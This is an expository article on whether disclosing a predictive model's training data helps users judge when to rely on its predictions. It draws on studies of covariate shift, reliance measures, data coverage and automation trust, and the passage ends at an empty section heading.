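# Telling users about a model's training data: does it help them judge when to trust a prediction?

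## Training data, reliability and what it means to trust a model correctly

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, from facts on record. A training procedure builds the model from past cases with known outcomes (the training data), adjusting it until its estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. In banks, hospitals and courts, the person making the decision often receives the model's prediction and must judge when to follow it.

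Training-data disclosure means giving a model's users information about its training data, from a chart of the whole data set to a warning about a single case. Models tend to do worse on cases unlike those they learned from, so users who know what the data contain might anticipate some of the errors. Testing whether they do requires distinguishing a few ideas that everyday talk of "trusting the computer" treats as one.

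### Where the data stop

Some courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be rearrested. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built a model for this task from US Department of Justice records on 40,551 defendants. It used seven attributes: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, prior failures to appear, and type of offence. For their experiment, they trained it only on defendants aged 25 and over, then used it to predict outcomes for younger ones, for whom it was about ten percentage points less accurate.

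To see why, suppose a simpler score uses only age, and the training procedure fits a straight line in which estimated risk is 39% minus 0.3 percentage points for each year of age. The numbers are invented.

| Age | Cases in the training data | Model's estimate | True rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0 | 33% | 45% |
| 25–34 | 4,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 35–44 | 3,000 | 27% | 27% |
| 45–54 | 2,000 | 24% | 24% |

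The line fits perfectly from age 25 upwards. The formula accepts any age, so the model also produces estimates for people under 25, but these only extend the trend measured in older people. In this example, the trend is steeper among the young, so the model underestimates their risk by twelve points. Lack of data makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and the estimate for a 21-year-old would have been fine if the straight line had happened to hold below 25.

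The *training data distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs, and with which outcomes, in the data a model learned from. A *familiar case* belongs to a kind that is well represented in that data, and an *unfamiliar case* belongs to a kind that is rare or absent. The technical terms are "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". Familiarity comes in degrees, and it depends on combinations of attributes as well as single ones. For example, a data set may include many women and many people with ten prior arrests, but hardly any women with ten prior arrests.

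Gaps like this rarely come from an experimenter deliberately removing data. The records used by Liu and colleagues had other gaps before any cut by age. Liu and colleagues kept only defendants whom a court had released, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would have turned up for trial. To protect privacy, they also kept only people whose attributes matched those of at least two others in the data, which removed unusual profiles.

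Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when the mix of cases changes between training and use but the relation of attributes to outcome stays the same. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it as a change in P(X) but not in P(Y|X), where X is the attributes and Y is the outcome. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a court starts scoring 19-year-olds with a model built on older defendants. If the court instead starts texting reminders of hearing dates, the relation itself changes, because a defendant with the same attributes becomes more likely to appear. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) lists this kind of change separately, as concept drift. The difference matters for disclosure because a user can learn from the old data that it contains no teenagers, but not that the court has since changed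 its practice.

Accuracy can fall under covariate shift even when the relation between attributes and outcome stays the same. The model learns only an approximation of that relation, fitted to the range of cases in its training data, and the approximation may be less accurate outside that range.

### What an ordinary explanation contains

Many systems show an explanation with each prediction. The most common kind is *feature importance*, which gives each attribute a number or colour to show the direction and size of its influence on the prediction. Liu and colleagues showed their participants a display that coloured each of the seven attributes by whether it pushed the prediction up or down.

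In the toy score, age's contribution can be calculated relative to a 40-year-old. Age adds 3 points to the estimated risk for a 30-year-old and 5.7 for a 21-year-old. Both figures accurately describe the model's arithmetic, and a user would see them in the same colour and format. But the training data includes 4,000 cases from the 30-year-old's age band and none from the 21-year-old's. A weight fitted to the whole data set applies to every case alike, so users can't tell from a list of contributions how many similar people the data included. A designer can add that information, but has to get it from the data because the weights do not contain it.

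### Trust, reliance, and being right on average

*Trust* is an attitude and *reliance* is a behaviour. The distinction goes back to Lee and See's (2004) review of research on automated systems, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust roughly as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because nothing better is available. Self-confidence and workload also affect reliance.

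Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity, which is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment instead of to the system in general. A person's trust can be very well calibrated overall but have no resolution, so *overall calibration* (a correct belief about the model's average reliability) needs to be distinguished from *case-level calibration* (trust that is higher on predictions more likely to be right).

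Take a model that makes predictions about 100 defendants and gets 83 right:

| Defendants | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over (familiar) | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Under 25 (unfamiliar) | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 83 | 83% |

A user can correctly believe that "this model is 83% accurate" and still make worse decisions by acting on that belief. The figure is an average that is too low for older defendants and too high for younger ones, and it doesn't help the user identify which 17 of every 100 predictions are wrong. A user who follows all 100 predictions makes 83 correct decisions. A user who reasons that about 17 must be wrong, and so overrules 17 at random, rejects about 14 correct predictions and fixes about 3 wrong ones, which leaves roughly 72 correct decisions.

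Knowing the two separate rates is better, but reversing every prediction about a young defendant would still be a mistake, because two in three of those predictions are correct. The user gains only by replacing the model's prediction with an independent judgement that is right more than two times in three for that group.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the value of judging predictions case by case depends on the kind of error a model makes. If its errors are random, with no detectable pattern, users do best to follow it every time if it performs better than they do on average, and to ignore it otherwise. Case-by-case judgement helps only when errors are systematic. Errors that cluster on cases unlike the training data are systematic, and disclosing that data could help users catch them.

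### Measuring what users do

The simplest measures sort a user's decisions by whether the prediction was right. *Over-reliance* means following wrong predictions and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct ones:

Over-reliance = wrong predictions followed ÷ all wrong predictions

Under-reliance = correct predictions rejected ÷ all correct predictions

Both have a weakness that Schemmer and colleagues point out. If a user's decision agrees with the model's, the user may have followed the model or may have thought the same thing all along. To tell these apart, the experimenter asks for an answer before showing the prediction and then allows a revision. (The procedure has a possible cost of its own, since someone who has committed to an answer may be inclined to defend it.) Attention then goes to the cases in which the first answer and the prediction differ, and two ratios describe what happens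 there:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Two hypothetical users each judge the 100 defendants, first alone and then with the model's yes-or-no prediction. Alone, each gets 68 right.

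| First answer | Prediction | Final answer | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 10 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 4 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 7 |

The measures follow directly:

| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
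| Over-reliance | 13 ÷ 17 = 76% | 8 ÷ 17 = 47% |
| Under-reliance | 10 ÷ 83 = 12% | 5 ÷ 83 = 6% |
| RAIR | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |
| RSR | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Final answers that match the model's | 86 | 86 |
| Final answers that are right | 77 | 87 |

The two users follow the model equally often. Each switches to its answer in 21 of the 35 disagreements and ends up siding with it 86 times. User A switches in 60% of disagreements whether the model is right or wrong, so shows no ability to tell when to trust it, and would have done better by always following it. User B switches mostly when the model is right. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for results in which person and model together beat both the person alone and the model alone. User B meets that standard, with 87 correct answers against 68 for the person alone and 83 for the model alone.

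In a yes-or-no task, a user who cannot tell good advice from bad will have a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 100%. A high RSR alone may only mean that the user rarely changes their answers. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a model, and gave half of them highlighted words as an explanation. Without the highlights, RSR was 72% and RAIR 30%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answers regardless of the advice. With highlights, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely moved (69%), which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much.

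The same experiment shows that a model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases a user sees. The model was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those they showed.

Comparing studies also requires checking the denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled set of measures. Its own formula for over-reliance divides the number of correct first answers that the user changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements between user and model. For User A that gives 6 ÷ 35, or 17%, compared with 76% from the simpler formula. Much of the gap comes from the seven cases in which user and model independently made the same mistake. The simpler formula counts these as over-reliance even though the advice didn't change the user's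 answer.

### What trust ratings leave out

Trust ratings are easier to collect than data on behaviour, and many studies of explanations report them. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, among them "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", which participants rated on a seven-point scale after finishing the task. None of the statements concerns a particular prediction, so Users A and B could give identical answers to all four. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so it barely changed, while RAIR rose by nine points.

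Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between people's trust in the system and their tendency to follow its advice, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. Because the experiment measured agreement with both good and bad advice, even a perfect correlation would not have shown that users who trusted the system more made better choices. It is also somewhat unclear what such scales measure, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures and treats the trust scale as a measure of "subjective reliance".

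People can say they trust a source less and still follow it more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 students answer reasoning questions and then receive advice, either in conversation with an AI assistant or as a one-line hint. On the final question the advice was always wrong, and the student had started out right and very confident. The students rated the conversational assistants as more likely to be mistaken than the hints, yet the assistants persuaded them 42% of the time and the hints 17%. A persuasive conversation is quite different from a risk score on a screen, so these percentages do not carry over to such scores. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who called AI unreliable but still relied on it heavily. A disclosure that makes users say they are more cautious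 may therefore leave their decisions unchanged. Only a record of those decisions, compared with when the model was right and wrong, can show whether they changed.

### Four forms of disclosure

Designers can tell users about the training data in several ways, which differ in how much the user still has to work out.

A *description of the whole data set* requires the most work from the user. For the court's risk score, it might be a bar chart of defendants by age, with none under 25. The user has to notice the gap, remember it when a 19-year-old's file comes up, and conclude that the prediction deserves less weight.

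With *training examples near the case*, the system shows the past defendants most similar to the 19-year-old. If the closest ones are all 25 or 26, the age gap is visible when the user makes the decision. The user must still notice that the match is poor and understand what that implies.

A *warning that the case is unfamiliar*, such as "this defendant is younger than anyone in the training data", saves users from having to compare the case with the data themselves. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested this type of information, in the form of a confidence score, on potential users of health applications. Users still have to infer that a prediction about an unfamiliar case is less reliable, and guess how much less.

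A *direct statement of where the model errs* also removes that step, for example by telling users that one in three predictions is wrong for defendants under 25. This form is the easiest to use, but it is also the hardest to produce because someone must first collect outcomes for enough young defendants to count the errors. A warning that a case is unfamiliar requires only the attributes of that case and of the training cases, so a court could issue one the first time a 19-year-old appears.

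## Why knowing the data should help, premise by premise

The argument that training-data disclosure helps users anticipate a model's errors has five premises:

1. The reliability of a prediction depends on how well the training data cover the case, meaning how many training cases resemble it.
2. The disclosure conveys that coverage.
3. The user can work out where the present case falls within it.
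4. The user draws the right conclusion about how reliable the prediction is.
5. When the model is weak, the user has something better to go on.

If any of these fails, disclosure may change what users believe without improving their decisions.

### Coverage and accuracy can come apart

Models often do worse in a new setting. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in a supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. This drop doesn't prove that unfamiliar patients were the problem, because accuracy can fall for other reasons.

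*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates three reasons a model may do worse on new data. In its example, a model trained on West Virginia census records to predict whether someone has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found hard to classify in West Virginia. People with the same attributes may have different chances of employment in the two states. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data, which is the only one of the three that would be a gap in coverage.

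To measure each part, Cai and colleagues build a comparison group from profiles common in both states. Each profile gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its shares of the two populations. A profile that makes up 10% of both gets a raw weight of 5%, while one that makes up 10% of one and 0.1% of the other gets about 0.1%. They then change one thing at a time, moving from West Virginia's mix of people to the comparison group, then swapping West Virginia's outcomes for Maryland's within that group, and finally moving from the comparison group to Maryland's full mix. The three changes in error add up to the whole drop. If each accounted for three of the nine points (a hypothetical split), a user who knew exactly who was missing from the West Virginia data could have anticipated only a third of the drop.

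Good coverage also helps little when outcomes are close to random. Suppose 1,000 past defendants share a profile and 500 of them missed a court date. A model can estimate the risk for that profile precisely, at 50% give or take about three points, but a yes-or-no prediction about the next such defendant still has only about a 50% chance of being right. More records would narrow the margin of error without making that prediction more accurate. In general, if a share p of people with identical attributes have the outcome, no yes-or-no prediction from those attributes can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p.

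A model can also be right about cases outside its training data, if a simple rule holds there too. If a taxi firm charges $3 plus $2 per kilometre, a straight line fitted to trips of up to 20 kilometres will correctly predict the fare for a 60-kilometre trip. A warning that the data contain no trip that long would be true, but a user who rejected the prediction because of it would be worse off.

*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) considers both the probability that a case is an outlier in the training data and the probability that it lies in an area where similar cases had different outcomes. Its "weak distrust measure" is the probability that at least one of these applies, assuming they are independent. For a case with a 10% chance of being an outlier and an 80% chance of lying in such a mixed area, the measure is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.08, or 82%. A disclosure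 about coverage alone would convey only the 10%. In the paper's experiments on real and synthetic data, models did worse on cases with higher distrust scores, which supports the idea that the data around a case carry information about reliability. But in its toy example, the model gets one of the two outliers right by luck.

Familiar cases can also have wrong labels. Finlayson and colleagues report that when the US agency that runs Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight. Reported mortality in this group fell, as one would expect if hospitals had started to apply the label to milder cases. A model trained on such records would have plenty of examples and could match the recorded diagnoses well, but still be a poor guide to who has the disease.

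Finally, a model can rely on an accidental correlation. One system for detecting hip fractures in X-rays depended heavily on the scanner model and the date of the order, and its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients who matched on those variables. In a commercial melanoma detector, specificity (the share of harmless lesions that it correctly clears) differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. In either case, the patient could resemble thousands of patients in the training data in every respect a doctor would think to check, such as age and complaint.

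Poor coverage in the training data gives users some reason to doubt a prediction. Good coverage gives them less reason to trust one, because it rules out only one source of error.

### What a disclosure can leave out

A disclosure describes only the attributes someone thought to include. A chart of the hip-fracture patients by age and sex would be accurate but contain nothing about scanners.

A bar chart's scale can also hide whether a group has enough data. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) counts a group as covered if the number of matching records reaches a threshold, and cites a rule of thumb of about 30. If a chart's tallest bar is ten centimetres high and stands for 4,000 people, the bar for 30 people is less than a millimetre high. A reader could hardly tell it from zero, even though 30 people would be adequate coverage by that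 rule.

A designer might list the gaps instead, but there can be far too many. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a small artificial data set that has as many yes-or-no attributes as records. Each record has a single "yes", on a different attribute from the others, and a group counts as covered if it includes more than half of the records. With 20 records and 20 attributes, there are 184,776 gaps, not counting those that are part of larger ones. Real data have more structure, and many gaps don't matter because the combination of attributes is impossible or absurd (teenagers with graduate degrees, for instance). But someone who knows the subject has to decide which gaps to report.

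*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's confidence score doesn't measure whether an input resembles its training data, so displaying the score can't replace telling users about that data. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate the two. It may also be unsure about a familiar animal that is hard to classify.

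### Ordinary on every attribute, absent as a combination

Suppose a 20-year-old defendant has twelve prior arrests, and the court's risk score comes with two histograms, one of age and one of prior arrests. The training data contain 10,000 people, including 1,000 under the age of 22 and 600 with twelve or more arrests. Both bars are easy to see, so the defendant looks familiar. But the same two histograms fit very different data sets:

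| | Twelve or more arrests | Fewer than twelve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A, under 22 | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Data set A, 22 and over | 540 | 8,460 | 9,000 |
| Data set B, under 22 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Data set B, 22 and over | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |

In data set A, the two attributes are unrelated and the model had 60 people to learn from, while in data set B it had none. The histograms are compatible with any number from 0 to 600, so even a careful reader couldn't narrow the range from them alone. Common sense helps a little, because arrests take time to accumulate, so data set B is probably closer to the truth. But the user has to supply that knowledge, since the disclosure doesn't include it.

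Asudeh and colleagues define coverage over combinations of attributes for this reason. They examined the criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published in its investigation of risk scores, and warned that the data include so few widowed Hispanic women that a model could label all of them highly likely to reoffend. They also found that a model with acceptable accuracy on a random test set could do badly on minority groups, and that adding data for those groups improved the model.

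However, counting combinations isn't enough to determine which cases are familiar. Seven attributes with four bands each make 16,384 possible profiles. With 40,000 defendants, that averages about 2.4 people per profile, so by the rule of 30 the average defendant would count as unfamiliar. Somebody has to decide which attributes matter and how close is close enough. Users of a histogram make that decision themselves, usually without realising it, while designers make it for users when they display similar training cases or a warning.

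Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave people training-data statistics for one attribute at a time. Participants predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Next to each of eight attributes, they saw how many people out of ten with that value earned more than $50,000, calculated from the model's training data. For one married male executive aged 50, none of the eight figures was above five in ten, though the chance for someone with all eight attributes could easily be higher. The figures also came without counts, so a rate calculated from a dozen people would have looked the same as one from thousands. Every participant in the main experiment saw the figures, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

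### From unfamiliar to unreliable

A user who correctly places a case still has to draw the right conclusion, and one wrong conclusion is quite natural. Suppose a chart shows how many defendants of each age missed court, and the bar for people under 25 is empty. A user could take this to mean that young defendants always turn up. In fact the data contain no young defendants, so the rate is zero divided by zero and the chart contains no evidence about them either way. (Whether people notice skewed data in the first place is a separate matter.)

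Even a user who avoids this mistake can't learn from the training data how much less accurate the model is on cases the data don't cover. Estimating that takes some knowledge of the world. For example, a user who knows that young people miss appointments far more often can guess that the model's estimate for a 20-year-old is too low, and roughly by how much. Without that knowledge, the user has only the general rule that unfamiliar cases are riskier.

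*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this point formally about explanations. It distinguishes the true answer to a case, the model's answer, and the model's error, meaning whether the two answers differ. An explanation that comes from the model can teach users what the model will answer, but to recognise an error they also need some idea of the true answer, which they can only get from what they already know about the task. The paper calls this knowledge intuition, and gives the example of believing that older people tend not to reoffend. In its experiments, participants agreed with predictions more often when the researchers took such intuitions away, and also when an explanation fit their intuitions.

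The proof doesn't apply directly to training data because, unlike an explanation of this kind, the data include actual outcomes, which are evidence about the true answers. But they don't include outcomes for the people who are missing, so a user judging an unfamiliar case is in much the same position as one who has only the explanation.

### Something better to go on

Suppose the premises so far hold. Out of 100 new cases, 80 are familiar, and the model is right on 90% of them. The other 20 are unfamiliar, and the model is right on 55% of them. The user, working alone, is right on 70% of both kinds.

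| What the user does | Familiar cases right (of 80) | Unfamiliar cases right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Always follows the model | 72 | 11 | 83 |
| Overrides it on the unfamiliar cases | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Overrides it on those and on 20 familiar cases | 68 | 14 | 82 |

Overriding here means replacing the model's prediction with the user's own judgement. If the disclosure leads the user to override every unfamiliar case and no familiar ones, it adds three correct decisions. But if it also leads the user to override 20 familiar cases, the result is worse than with no disclosure. Overriding an unfamiliar case gains 0.15 correct decisions on average (70% minus 55%), while overriding a familiar case loses 0.20 (90% minus 70%). Overriding therefore helps only if more than 57% of the overridden cases are unfamiliar (0.20 ÷ 0.35), and in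 the last row only half are.

The example also assumes the user is equally good at both kinds of case. A user who is right on 75% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones still averages 70%. If that user overrides the model only on the unfamiliar cases, the total is 72 + 10 = 82, again below the 83 from always following the model. This could easily happen, because a case that is rare in the data may be rare in the user's experience too.

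Zhang and colleagues found something similar. In their main experiment, 72 people recruited online each judged 40 census profiles, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and the model's. Some of them also saw a confidence score, which was how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. Showing the score tests what happens once users know when to doubt a model, although it doesn't tell them about the training data. Those who saw it relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, whereas the others relied on it about equally at all confidence levels. The score therefore made users' trust better calibrated, but their final answers were no more accurate.

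The reason seems to be that people and the model struggled with the same profiles. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model at every level of confidence. Even when they had good reason to doubt a prediction, they had no better one to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues tried to give half the participants an advantage by withholding the most informative attribute (marital status) from the model and telling those participants so, but this made no significant overall difference.

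Even in the ideal case, disclosure raises accuracy only from 83% to 86%. An experiment would need about 2,300 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. Many experiments of this kind are much smaller, so a null result on accuracy may just mean that the study was too small to detect the effect.

### The general doubt about explanations

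Many researchers doubt that explanations of any kind help people tell good predictions from bad ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three data sets with a model about as accurate as the participants. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

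Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the field rests on a false assumption that explanations calibrate trust. In some experiments they cite, people treated explanations as a general sign of competence and didn't evaluate their content. In others, placebo explanations with no useful information earned about as much trust as genuine ones. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points because the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

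Zhang and colleagues ran a second, smaller experiment that suggests how this can happen. They showed nine people a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, and found no sign that the chart calibrated their trust. With nine people making 40 decisions each, this is weak evidence. But in their examples of low-confidence predictions, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, a sensible reason that would often appear with high-confidence predictions too. If explanations look equally sensible whether or not a prediction is likely to be right, users can't use them to tell which predictions to trust.

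How far this applies to training data depends on the form of disclosure. Afroogh and colleagues say their critique covers only explanations constructed after the fact for a complex model, not transparency in general. A warning about an unfamiliar case, or a display of similar training cases, can look different when the model is likely to be wrong, which the attribute charts failed to do. A description of the whole data set looks the same next to every prediction. The sceptics' objection applies more strongly to it, because a chart of 40,000 past cases could easily impress users and make them trust all of the model's predictions more.

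Some evidence also suggests that the content of an explanation matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI system, found that explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% when they referred to specific evidence in the question. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work on language models in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. The comparison with training data is loose, though, because users can't check a prediction about whether a defendant will come to court against a list of past defendants, as they can check an answer against its source.

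Making people more sceptical can also make some of their decisions worse. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested contrastive explanations, which present the case for and against a claim. These explanations reduced over-reliance, but people became less accurate on the claims for which an ordinary one-sided explanation would have been right. Similarly, in the example above, distrusting 20 familiar cases reduced the number of correct decisions from 86 to 82.

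An experiment has to measure reliance separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases to show which of these effects a disclosure has. If reliance rises for both, users are treating the disclosure as a sign that the model is competent. If it falls for both, the disclosure has only made them wary. If it falls only for unfamiliar cases, that would mean users understood the disclosure, even if their decisions didn't improve because they had no good alternative to the model.

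## What automation research found about telling operators when an aid fails

Well before machine learning was common, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were asking when an operator should follow an automated aid. Lee and See begin their review with cases in which operators got this wrong. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators did the opposite and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The field calls these errors misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

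One remedy researchers tried was telling operators why or when an aid fails. Training-data disclosure uses the same idea, but the failures in the older experiments were often simple enough to describe in a sentence.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in an aid. *Performance* is what the aid does, including how reliable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

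The court's risk score has an accuracy of 83%, which is information about performance. It combines seven attributes using weights fitted to past defendants, which is information about process. A statement that its designers meant it only for defendants aged 25 and over would be information about purpose.

Training-data disclosure mainly describes process, because the training procedure used the data to set the weights. It may also give a clue to purpose. If the data include nobody under 25, the designers may not have meant the score for younger people, or they may have had no records for them. The disclosure doesn't cover performance unless someone adds a count of errors.

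Users therefore have to infer performance from process. Lee and See say that people can do this, but trust suffers when their inferences don't match what they observe. In the earlier example, a user might conclude from the gap in the data that the model would fail on defendants under 25. The model was correct for 67% of them, so the user would mostly see it succeed and might stop believing that the gap mattered.

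In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note that experimenters often leave participants to explain the system to themselves, without acknowledging that they are doing so. Someone who receives a chart of the training data also has to do much of the explaining themselves.

### A reason for errors can make people forgiving

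*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with advice from an automated aid, whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

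A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a reason can have this effect. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the aid is a good one, which errs on one slide in ten, and a 20% chance that it is a poor one, which errs on four in ten. The user then sees it make an error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the aid is good becomes:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

So a single error lowers the user's confidence from 80% to 50%. Now suppose the user has learned that shadows can look like a person, and the slide contains such a shadow. If good and poor aids both err on half of these slides, the calculation becomes:

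(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

The error no longer helps the user tell a good aid from a poor one, so their confidence doesn't change. This reasoning is sound if shadows caused the error. But a user who blames shadows for every error will remain 80% confident in a poor aid no matter how often it fails.

The same could happen with training data. A user who knows that a model was trained on data from few young defendants may excuse its errors about them and think no worse of it in general. That would be reasonable if the errors occurred only with young defendants. But the user's decisions improve only if the user also relies less on the model for the next young defendant.

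More recent research gives some reason to worry about this. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) of studies on *transparency*. The term covers any information that helps users understand what an automated system is doing and why, including its own confidence ratings and the raw data behind a prediction. The results are effect sizes, which put measurements from different tasks on a common scale:

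| Effect of transparency on | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency increased operators' dependence on automation about four times as much when the automation failed as in routine operation, although ideally it would reduce dependence during failures. It also reduced errors less than half as much during failures as in routine operation. Because it still reduced errors, the extra dependence can't have been entirely harmful. The averages combine many kinds of information, so we can't tell from them whether naming the conditions of failure would have worked better than explaining the system in general.

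### Knowing when an aid fails can make reliance selective

If operators know the conditions in which an aid fails, they can be careful in those conditions and follow it in others. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this in a real-time simulation of air traffic control. Controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a little training that included a warning about this weakness.

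As Masalonis had predicted, the trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight. But their overall performance was no better than that of the other group. They reported more conflicts, both real and imagined, which researchers call a shift in *bias*: people become readier to give one answer without becoming better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Suppose each group judges 100 pairs of aircraft that are in conflict and 100 that are not (the numbers are invented):

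| | Real conflicts reported | Safe pairs reported as conflicts | Correct judgements (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained controllers | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| Trained controllers | 88 | 18 | 170 |

The totals are equal, but the trained controllers may be doing better, because a missed conflict can end in a collision, while a false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary change of course. Measuring accuracy alone would not show this difference.

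Trained controllers were also more likely to say they accepted the tool's judgements without question, which was mostly appropriate because the tool was usually right. Perhaps they took a warning about one weakness to mean that the tool was sound everywhere else. The controllers reported this themselves, though, and their answers may not match what they did. Trained controllers' acceptance was unrelated to their trust, whereas the two were related in the untrained group. The lower trust in Free Flight may therefore not have led them to question the tool more.

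Evidence from monitoring tasks is more encouraging. People are bad at noticing failures when automation is highly reliable and its reliability stays constant. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how an automated system's reliability depended on context. These operators detected significantly more failures than participants in previous experiments, who were told nothing about reliability. They also seemed to allocate their attention more efficiently. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the improvement.

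Telling operators when an aid is likely to fail could help them catch more failures with the same amount of attention. Suppose a system fails ten times in 100 minutes, and an operator with other duties can watch it for only 20 minutes. Watching at random times would catch two failures on average. If eight of the ten failures occur during a known 20-minute phase, watching during that phase would catch eight, without the operator having to become more sceptical or more skilled.

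### Information at the moment of decision

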